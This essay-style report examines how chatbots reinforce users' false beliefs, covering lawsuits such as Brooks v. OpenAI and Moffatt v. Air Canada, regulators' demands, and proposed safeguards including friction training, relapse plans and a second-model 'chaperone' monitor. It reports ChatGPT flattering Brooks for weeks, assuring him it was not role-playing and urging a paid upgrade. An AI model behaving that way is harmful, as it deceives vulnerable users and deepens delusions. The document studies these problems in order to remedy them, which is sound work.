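In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's message box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI also told people in its terms of use not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. In Brooks's lawsuit, his lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project describe how new users accepted those terms in October 2025. Users entered a name and date of birth and clicked a large black "Continue" button. A fainter line above it stated that clicking meant agreeing to the terms, which were on another page. The lawyers say the terms required arbitration and limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid. They allege that the page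 was designed to stop people reading the terms, and argue that the terms are therefore invalid.

A warning can help a company in court while doing little for the person who reads it. The short warning asks users to check without telling them how. Brooks in a sense took that advice, since he asked for a reality check more than fifty times. He needed to know that ChatGPT tended to agree with him and that asking it again would prove little. Even that might not have been enough, because flattery influenced Cheng's participants just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

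### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and learned that Air Canada did not give the discount after a trip. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

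The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) decided the dispute. This tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. It treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- What the chatbot told Moffatt was untrue or misleading.
- Air Canada had been negligent in giving that information.
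- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- This reliance had cost Moffatt money.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot said. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether a page or a chatbot provides it.

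He also asked why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to think the page was more reliable than the chatbot. Moffatt had even phoned an Air Canada employee about the size of the discount, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying after the trip.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The damages seem to be C$20 too low because of two errors in his addition. He put the total Moffatt had paid C$10 too low and the total with the discount C$10 too high.

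Riehl disbelieved what ChatGPT told him, whereas Moffatt believed Air Canada's chatbot and had good reason to. Air Canada wrote its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them before any customer asked. OpenAI has no such authoritative reference for all the subjects people raise with ChatGPT, let alone for their families. The Moffatt ruling is therefore a strong but not binding precedent for cases in which a shop's or bank's chatbot misstates the company's own policies. It is much less useful to someone whose chatbot agreed that their brother was a thief.

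The conversation also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been a much simpler program than ChatGPT. Rivers's reasoning did not depend on the technology.

### What 42 attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US jurisdictions wrote to thirteen AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists New York and Florida among the signatories but not California, where several of the companies are based.

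The attorneys general quoted ChatGPT's assurance to Brooks that it was not role-playing, among other replies. They made sixteen requests and wanted the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several concern children. Those with most bearing on false beliefs ask companies to:

- test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results
- train the people who rate replies to recognise these outputs
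- show a permanent warning on the screen where users type
- recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs
- let outside researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval
- tell users directly if they have been exposed to potentially harmful outputs

The attorneys general also asked companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. This addresses Osler's worry that agreeable chatbots are more profitable. It is doubtful that a company could separate the two, since the same executives are ultimately responsible for both.

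The request to notify users could have made a difference to Brooks. When Steven Adler later ran OpenAI's own classifiers, they detected how rarely ChatGPT disagreed with him. A message from the company in the second week would have come from outside the conversation, unlike ChatGPT's reassurances. OpenAI could have used it to tell him that the chatbot's agreement was no evidence for his theory, without having to judge the mathematics.

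However, the definition of a delusional output is too broad. It covers anything false or likely to mislead, even a wrong date for a battle, as well as replies in which the chatbot presents itself as human. The request for notices applies only to potentially harmful outputs, but somebody at the company has to decide which of the many false answers could do harm. If the company sends too many notices, people will stop reading them.

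The attorneys general wrote that "the onus falls on the company" to watch for harmful outputs after release and correct them. They based this on general duties in state law, such as warning users of risks and not selling defective products, and said the companies might be breaking those laws. But the letter doesn't establish that any of the thirteen companies broke the law, because it is a demand and much of its account of the harm comes from press reports and lawsuits.

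### Brooks's lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles in November 2025. His was one of seven suits that two legal organisations filed on the same day, some of them for families of people who had died by suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists his claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. He brings each claim both as strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and as negligence. He also sues under California's unfair competition law. He wants damages and an order requiring OpenAI to protect other users.

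A product can be defective under California law because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Brooks's lawyers say GPT-4o, the model he used, fails both tests. To win on strict liability, they must first persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product.

They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. They also infer from a document OpenAI published about GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. If true, this would matter a good deal, because the Lee study and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* both found that GPT-4o did worse as conversations went on. In August 2025, three months after Brooks's episode, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations.

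Brooks also bought a subscription. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT urged him to do so within a week of his first questions about his theory, saying "the upgrade will remove friction" and let them work together almost like lab partners.

Some of the lawyers' language goes further than their evidence. They say that ChatGPT deliberately lied, which attributes an intention to the program. They also say that OpenAI sold it "without a single warning to consumers", which is hard to reconcile with the warning about mistakes under the message box. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that a general warning about mistakes does not inform users that the chatbot may flatter them for three weeks.

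OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to a statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*. The company said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support. This does not answer the claim that the training failed in Brooks's case.

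In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted a request to handle Brooks's case together with other suits against OpenAI, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation is at an early stage, and Brooks's allegations remain unproven.

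If the case reaches a jury, the jurors may be able to divide responsibility between the plaintiff and OpenAI. California juries have been able to do this by percentage, even under strict liability, since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). If they put the plaintiff's losses at $100,000 and found him 20% at fault, he would receive $80,000. OpenAI could argue that he ignored his brother, and the plaintiff's lawyers could reply that ChatGPT had given him reasons to do so.

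### Laws about suicide, and an order about delusions

The attorneys general relied mostly on old laws that apply to any product. New laws on companion chatbots are more specific, but they deal mainly with suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person.

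Neither law requires a company to act just because a user has lost touch with reality. Reminders would probably have done little for Chail, since Sarai told him it was a robot and he still expected to join it after death. Brooks's false belief was about mathematics, so a reminder would not have addressed it.

Legislators had good reasons to start with suicide. A message about wanting to die is often explicit, and referring the user to a crisis line is sensible even if the company has misread the message. But a belief about a colleague or an inheritance may be true, and no standard response is suitable whether it is true or false.

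A court can act on a particular case even where a general law would be hard to write. In April 2026 a woman in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. He had recently left a mental health facility. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

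Kahn's order was temporary and did not decide whether the woman's account was true. Its purpose was also to protect her from her former boyfriend, rather than to protect him from ChatGPT. Still, it shows that a court can require a chatbot company to act over an allegedly deluded user when someone outside the conversation brings evidence. She could tell the judge what he had done, while OpenAI would otherwise have had mostly his side of it.

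### Who should have to check

The case for leaving the check to users is that they have the information and have to live with the decision. The woman who suspects her brother can ask to see the bank statements. A company held responsible for every mistaken belief might make its chatbot refuse all personal questions, which would be a loss to the many people who use it sensibly. The law also mostly lets adults rely on horoscopes and bad advice from friends.

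This argument is strongest when the user knows how to check properly. Brooks mostly checked by asking ChatGPT again, and OpenAI knew far better than he did that its chatbot might simply agree with him.

The company can also correct a fault once for everybody. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask an airline's chatbot about fares, and each spends ten minutes comparing the answer with the rules. That takes more than 16,000 hours in total, while an employee could probably correct the chatbot in a day. OpenAI can also test a model on long conversations before release, which no user can do. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than Grok 4.20, a difference that users did not cause.

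But a provider with too much responsibility would have to scan all its users' private conversations to find the few people who are losing touch with reality. It would wrongly suspect many of the others, and it still could not find out whether the brother took the money.

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Applied to chatbots, this rule assigns the cost of different mistakes to different parties. Air Canada could check its own fare rules more easily than Moffatt could. Mostafavi could look up a case more easily than OpenAI could guarantee that ChatGPT would never invent one. The woman can phone the bank or her mother, and no company can do that for her.

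This seems the fairest of the three, provided that the difficulty of checking includes knowing that a check is needed and being well enough to make it. For a man in a manic episode, that may be too hard, however easily he could open another chat. The people around him may then be able to check most easily, if he still talks to them. The company usually can't tell whether his story is true, but it can see that he has been typing for ten hours a day and that its chatbot has almost never disagreed with him.

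## Proposals to make chatbots question the user or call in a second reader

A company that sees its chatbot has almost never disagreed with a user could make the chatbot question the user, or it could have a second reader judge the conversation. The second reader would be a separate model or a fresh session of the same one. Psychiatrists, computer scientists and chatbot companies have proposed versions of both, and users can call in a second reader themselves by opening a new chat. Hardly anyone has tried these designs on people who hold false beliefs, so most of the evidence comes from test questions and invented conversations.

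### Why chatbots accept what users take for granted

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to keep her mother comfortable and mentions in passing that her mother's lymphoma is too advanced to treat. Doctors can often treat advanced lymphoma, so the most useful reply would begin by saying so. A chatbot that answers only her question may give good advice about pain relief while her mother goes without a treatment that could help.

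When a speaker takes something for granted, listeners usually accept it and carry on, which linguists call accommodation. If a colleague says she is late because her sister's car broke down, nobody asks her to prove that she has a sister. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026), Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky argue that chatbots accommodate users in the same way and lack epistemic vigilance, a listener's readiness to doubt what a speaker says or takes for granted. They found that people and models are both influenced by whether the claim is the main point of the message, how the speaker words it, and how reliable its source seems. This helps explain how a model could reject a myth when someone asks about it directly, yet leave it unchallenged in a question about something else.

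They also tried some very simple remedies, such as adding the phrase "wait a minute", which English speakers use to object to something a speaker has slipped in. Adding it made models significantly better at challenging users' assumptions on three existing tests, two about misinformation and one about sycophancy, and the models still seldom objected when nothing was wrong.

The phrase can only prompt a model to use knowledge it already has, as in the lymphoma case. If a user asks how to confront a brother about stolen money, a vigilant model could at least avoid writing as though the theft were established.

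Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues (2025) report in *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* that the framing of a prompt systematically changes whether models correct misinformation. A remedy that works on one set of test questions may therefore work less well for people who phrase their questions differently.

### Asking before answering

A chatbot can also ask what the user means, or how he knows. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Omar Shaikh and colleagues took conversations between people and had models write replies at points where a person had replied. The models' replies were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain grounding acts, such as asking for clarification or checking that the other person had understood. The study also found that training models on people's preferences reduced these acts. That is plausible, since a rater comparing two replies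 will often prefer one that gives an answer over one that asks a question.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) turned to logs of people using chatbots. Models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, since the human comparison includes hotel and train bookings, which require asking for details such as dates. More usefully, early failures of grounding predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. They also trained a program to forecast when a conversation needed a grounding act, and built a test, RIFTS, from real cases in which a model should have asked a question but didn't. The leading models of early 2025 did poorly on it.

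Even a model that passed such a test might not check the user's beliefs. If a user says a colleague is plotting, "Which colleague do you mean?" is a good clarifying question, but a chatbot that asks only that accepts the claim. To test the belief, the chatbot has to ask what the user saw or heard and whether there could be another explanation.

Questions also take up the user's time, and companies know this. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the instructions that Claude reads at the start of every conversation in Anthropic's apps. The version of 16 April 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, says that people usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". It tells Claude to ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, and to try to avoid putting more than one question in a reply. This is sensible for someone who wants a recipe, but it discourages the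 questions that Shaikh's group would like models to learn to ask.

The same instructions tell Claude to use its tools before it asks the user, for example by searching or checking a calendar. That partly addresses Osler's worry about constant questions, since a Claude connected to her calendar could look up tomorrow's presentation without asking her.

### Training for friction

Friction is a deliberate interruption, question or objection that makes the user stop and reconsider. The *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) is a method for training models to supply it. The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund the work through a programme called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions.

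One part of the method's training teaches a model to recognise when the people in a conversation hold conflicting beliefs about their task, and the other teaches the same model to write an intervention that would help them look at the evidence again. In three tests, this training produced more concise and understandable interventions than rival methods did.

These tests involve people working on a problem together. If one of them thinks the red block weighs ten grams and another thinks twenty, the model can point out the conflict and suggest weighing it again. A lone user in a delusional spiral has nobody in the chat who disagrees with him, so the model would have to supply the opposing view itself, without objecting by reflex. If it objected to nine ideas in ten, good or bad, its objections would help users judge their ideas no more than equally frequent praise would.

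Friction could also drive users away, since people tend to trust agreeable chatbots more. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes how the company has already faced this trade-off between friction and appeal to users. Its researchers had newer Claude models continue conversations in which older ones might have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found in testing that this could feel excessive to the user. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, its flagship model at the time, and thinks this probably explains that model's lower score.

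The 10% looks worse than it is, because Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, and some may have needed no correction. In simulated conversations that the new models handled from the start, all three scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. They seem much better at avoiding these problems than at correcting them in a conversation already under way.

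### Plans a user makes while well

People who have had a psychotic episode often agree a relapse plan with their doctors, which lists the early signs and what to do about them. A group led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, proposed in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026 that such plans should cover chatbots too. The group had examined twenty media reports of delusions linked to AI. Mint quotes its four proposals:

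- "personalised instruction protocols", which tell the chatbot how to treat this particular user
- "reflective check-ins", in which the conversation stops so that the user can take stock
- "digital advance statements", in which the user sets out while well what should happen if they become ill
- "escalation safeguards", which bring in other people when the risk is high

Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a "digital safety plan" that the patient and the clinical team would write together. They would try to anticipate how the patient's thinking and chatbot use might change early in a relapse.

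For example, a man whose last two episodes began with sleepless nights and a belief that number plates carried messages for him could write this down with his nurse for the chatbot to read in every conversation. If he later asks it at 4 a.m. what a series of number plates means, the chatbot can remind him of what he wrote, ask how he has been sleeping, and suggest that he call the nurse in the morning. It still has no information about the number plates, but it has information about him that does not come from his present state of mind. He may also take his own words more seriously than a warning from a company.

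He could also delete the plan that night or open a different chatbot. The plan can protect him only if he gives a technology company an account of his psychiatric history and the company keeps it available in every chat. Some people will reasonably refuse. The plan might also raise a false alarm when a new baby has him up at four in the morning, though a question about sleep would do little harm.

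These plans would miss many of the people at risk. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot were in their first episode, and few people write a relapse plan before a first episode. But most of these patients had taken psychiatric medication before, so a doctor could have raised the subject. Morrin told Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis* that clinicians should understand language models and feel comfortable asking patients how much they use them. Asking takes a minute of an appointment and requires nothing from the companies.

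None of the four proposals was published with a trial testing it. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes outlining safeguards as an urgent need. A doctor should present such a plan as a reasonable precaution with unknown effects.

Other psychiatrists want companies to do more. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that platforms detect very heavy use, suggest breaks and sleep, and quickly connect users to human support when there are signs of danger. A platform can remind a user to sleep without anyone having to decide whether the user's belief is true. OpenAI already shows gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. These will also interrupt users with good reason to continue, such as a novelist on deadline, but those users can ignore them.

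Bringing in human staff is far more expensive. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* proposes it only for clinical products, where trained staff would receive the worrying conversations. It would be hard to extend to everyone. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 800 million weekly users, staff would have to read eight million extra private conversations every week, all from people with nothing wrong with them. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 33,000 people.

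### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish guidelines that mention beliefs of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should acknowledge how the user feels, but not support or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause distress. It should also try to recognise signs of delusions or mania.

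In one of the sample exchanges, a user who shows no distress writes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The approved reply suggests that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether he has ever thought of something that the newscasters did not mention. This is a real attempt at reality testing, because the question is about the observations he is most likely to have overlooked, which only he can supply.

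In a second example, the user is becoming stressed and wants reasons the newscasters might be targeting him. The approved reply declines to give any, says that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. OpenAI considers asking the gentler question a minor failing here, because it ignores his distress. Both choices seem right, though the gentler reply opens with "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link", which a frightened person could take as agreement. OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft is harder to misread.

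A third user has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Under the guidelines, the model should encourage him to rest and talk to someone, and simply listing the flights is a violation. Without the remark about universal truths, he could be a student at the end of exams, and a model that refused to look up a fare for every tired person would be very irritating. The guidelines also tell models never to quit a conversation about mental health, which prevents them from abandoning someone in distress but also from breaking off a spiral by leaving.

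Anthropic gives Claude a similar instruction. If someone shows signs of mania, psychosis or "loss of attachment with reality" without knowing it, Claude should avoid reinforcing the associated beliefs and share its concerns openly, and it may suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. It should also watch for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. But it should not treat a user's reasonable disagreement as a sign that the user has lost touch with reality. Without that caveat, a model told to be alert to delusion might see it in anyone who rejected its answer, including people who were right.

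Anthropic can also attach a reminder to the end of a user's message in a long conversation to help Claude keep following its instructions. This placement makes sense if earlier messages gradually pull a model away from its instructions, because the reminder is among the last things the model reads.

A model may not follow its company's guidelines. Claude Opus 4.7 still endorsed some delusions in *DelusionEval*. But Anthropic adds these instructions only in its own apps, and the replay probably ran without them, so Claude may do better in the apps. Kirgis's comparison of ChatGPT's app with its API is a reason to test this before assuming it.

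### A chaperone for the conversation

A chatbot reads its earlier replies as its own, however well the company instructs it. A second model can read the same conversation without having taken part in it. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) built such a reader in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*. It looks for one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot, which they call a parasocial relationship, but not for false beliefs.

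The chaperone works in four steps:

1. The user or the chatbot adds a message.
2. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.1, reads the whole conversation so far and decides whether it shows a parasocial relationship.
3. It does this five times, and the system counts the votes.
4. If there are enough votes, the system blocks the conversation or has a model rewrite the chatbot's reply.

The researchers had Claude invent thirty conversations of twenty messages each. In ten, the user became attached to the chatbot, in another ten, the chatbot was only sycophantic, and the other ten were ordinary. The table shows how many of each kind the chaperone would have blocked under three voting rules.

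| Votes needed to block | Attached | Sycophantic | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

When all five votes were required, the chaperone made no mistakes and caught the conversations showing attachment after an average of 2.2 messages, counting the user's and the chatbot's separately. Rath and colleagues chose this strict rule because a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation, while the chaperone usually gets another chance to catch a missed case at the next message.

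The invented conversations were very easy to judge, though. In one, the chatbot tells a lonely user that spending Friday with it is better than any party, and in another it says that it worships him. Claude wrote these lines and another copy of Claude recognised them, so the test may partly measure whether Claude's idea of a parasocial relationship is consistent. Five votes from one model are also far from independent. The sample of twenty harmless conversations is small, too. Even a chaperone that wrongly blocked 14% of such conversations would pass all twenty about one time in twenty.

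Rath and colleagues estimate that their system would use about ten times the tokens of an ordinary chatbot, since it reads the user's message five times and the reply five times in each exchange. They suggest stopping as soon as one vote is negative, which in a harmless conversation would usually mean two readings per exchange instead of ten. Smaller models might reduce the computation further.

A chaperone can help with false beliefs because it can judge how the conversation is going. It could detect that a chatbot has praised the same theory for two weeks, or has advised a user to ignore his brother, without settling whether the theory is right. OpenAI's classifiers could have done much the same with Brooks's chat. But a chaperone has only the text to go on. If a user reports that his wife has been reading his messages, the chaperone has no more information about her than the chatbot does,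 and the report may well be true.

A rewritten reply may also be bland. When one user says that the chatbot is the only source he trusts now, it congratulates him in the original reply on seeing through the media's lies. In the rewrite, it advises him not to rely on any single source, to compare several outlets and to look for primary sources. This is much better, but it is impersonal, and the chatbot doesn't ask why he has stopped trusting everyone else. Rath and colleagues produced such rewrites as samples and did not test how users would react to them.

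Privacy depends on who runs the chaperone. If the chatbot's own maker does, no new company sees the messages, but a parent, an employer or an outside firm would gain access to them. People who know that someone is reading may take their strangest ideas to a chatbot without a chaperone.

### Handing the reply to another model

OpenAI added a related design to ChatGPT in 2025. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. This second reader writes the reply itself, unlike a chaperone, which only judges one. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

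Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, many of whom had chosen the model and were fond of it. In a message that Willison (2025) reproduces, he explained that the system decides whether to switch models for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

Their irritation is understandable, since OpenAI was replacing their choice without asking them. Announcing each switch would be more honest than waiting for users to ask, but a worried person would also learn that a machine had judged him. Someone who already suspects that others are interfering with his conversations might take either a notice or an unexplained change of tone as proof.

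On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published results for an updated GPT-5. In difficult real conversations about mental health, its replies fell short of OpenAI's guidelines 65% less often than those of the August version. Clinicians who compared 677 replies on such topics found 39% fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's own automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%.

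The last figure is the most striking but probably the least informative. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, so the starting score was bound to be low. The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* says the jump "sounds suspiciously like overfitting", meaning that OpenAI may have trained the model on material too close to the test. The other two figures suggest a real but smaller improvement. Across OpenAI's mental health topics, even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

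These results don't show what routing achieves, because they describe an updated model and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same conversations with and without the switch. Reasoning also may not be what helps, since GPT-5.4's replies did not clearly improve when Moore's group let it reason for longer about real delusional conversations. Handing a message from GPT-4o to a safer model would still help if the safer model's training was better, and its more careful reply would then become part of the conversation history that shapes the next reply.

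### Taking an idea to a fresh chat

A user can call in a second reader without waiting for a company to install one. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is written for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot. It points out that far more of them have been fooled than have discovered anything. It advises them to take the idea to a leading model they have never discussed it with, and to decide beforehand how they will respond to the verdict.

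The user should first switch off cross-chat memory, or the old conversation may influence the new one. Leaving out whose idea it is also helps, because a model prone to flattery is then less likely to favour the idea for its author's sake. Writing "I found this online and it looks like nonsense" is no better than claiming the idea, since the model may now agree with the sceptic. The user can test for this by asking twice in separate chats, once as an admirer and once as a doubter. If the verdict changes with the wording of the question, it is weak evidence about the idea.

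In the comments on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a reader objects to deciding in advance and thinks people should engage with the model's actual criticisms. The post's author replies that people who have been fooled already have plenty of feedback on the details but lack a judgment of the whole, and can easily dismiss an unwelcome one unless they have committed themselves in advance. Brooks's experience supports the author, since ChatGPT rebutted each of Gemini's objections and only the overall verdict changed his mind.

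The author had tried the advice on several cases and planned to drop Gemini from the recommended models because it flattered users too readily, even with the suggested prompt. That was in 2025, and the criticism may now apply to a different model. Another suggestion is to ask whether anyone has done the work before. A model will readily call an idea new when asked directly, but is less likely to report that a long search found nothing.

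The advice can also do harm. One commenter recognised his own project in the post's description and felt "crushed and humiliated". He half convinced himself that the post did not apply to him and carried on with dread. The experts he wrote to never answered, so he decided to prepare the work for peer review, where someone would have to read it. He warns that people with sensible ideas may give up. That risk is real, but briefly delaying a good idea seems less harmful than losing three weeks, as Brooks did.

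### One theory, three readers

A piano tuner believes he can predict earthquakes from the phases of the moon. Over three weeks, a chatbot has helped him refine his formula and given it a name. He has used the formula to pick 50 dates, and on 47 of them an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more struck somewhere in the world. The earthquakes were all real, but roughly 1,500 of that size occur each year, or about four a day, so almost any 50 dates would have done as well.

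He first asks in the long chat whether the discovery is real. The model reads three weeks of its own encouragement and replies that 47 out of 50 is far beyond chance. It may have learned in training how common earthquakes are, but nothing in the conversation prompts it to take that into account.

Next he opens a fresh chat with memory off. He writes that a method picked fifty dates, that 47 of them had an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more somewhere, and asks how impressive this is. A competent model will probably tell him that about four such earthquakes happen every day. If he writes instead that the method "correctly predicted 47 out of 50 earthquakes", he accidentally leaves out the decisive detail of what counted as a correct prediction. The model can learn this only by asking, so a fresh chat helps much more if the model also asks questions.

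He then sends the accurate description to another company's model. It probably gives the same answer, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be, because the two models may share mistakes.

Invented numbers can show how much each reader's approval is worth. Suppose one amateur theory in a thousand is sound. The long chat approves 95% of both sound and unsound theories. A fresh chat approves 80% of sound theories and 20% of unsound ones. The other company's model has the same approval rates as the fresh chat on its own, but it tends to approve what the fresh chat approved. It approves 90% of the sound theories that the fresh chat approved and 60% of the unsound ones.

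| Who has approved the theory | Effect on the odds | Chance that it is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody yet | None | 0.1% |
| The long chat | 95 / 95 = 1 | 0.1% |
| A fresh chat | 80 / 20 = 4 | 0.4% |
| A fresh chat, then the other model | 4 × (90 / 60) = 6 | 0.6% |

Approval from the long chat is no evidence that the theory is right. Approval from both of the other readers multiplies the odds that it is right by six, but the theory is still almost certainly wrong. A user who opens a fresh chat hoping for confirmation will therefore learn little if he gets it. A fresh chat is useful for its objections, which he can look into. The tuner can use the US Geological Survey's public catalogue to check how common earthquakes are, without trusting any of the three readers.

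If he had asked whether his sister was hiding letters from him, all three would have had only his account, with no catalogue to check it against. A good second reader could point this out and ask whether he had spoken to her.

The tuner can put his earthquake formula to a harder test. Only about fifteen earthquakes a year reach magnitude 7. He can use the formula to pick twenty dates in the coming year on which one will strike, give the list to a friend, and wait. Twenty dates chosen at random would be right about once.
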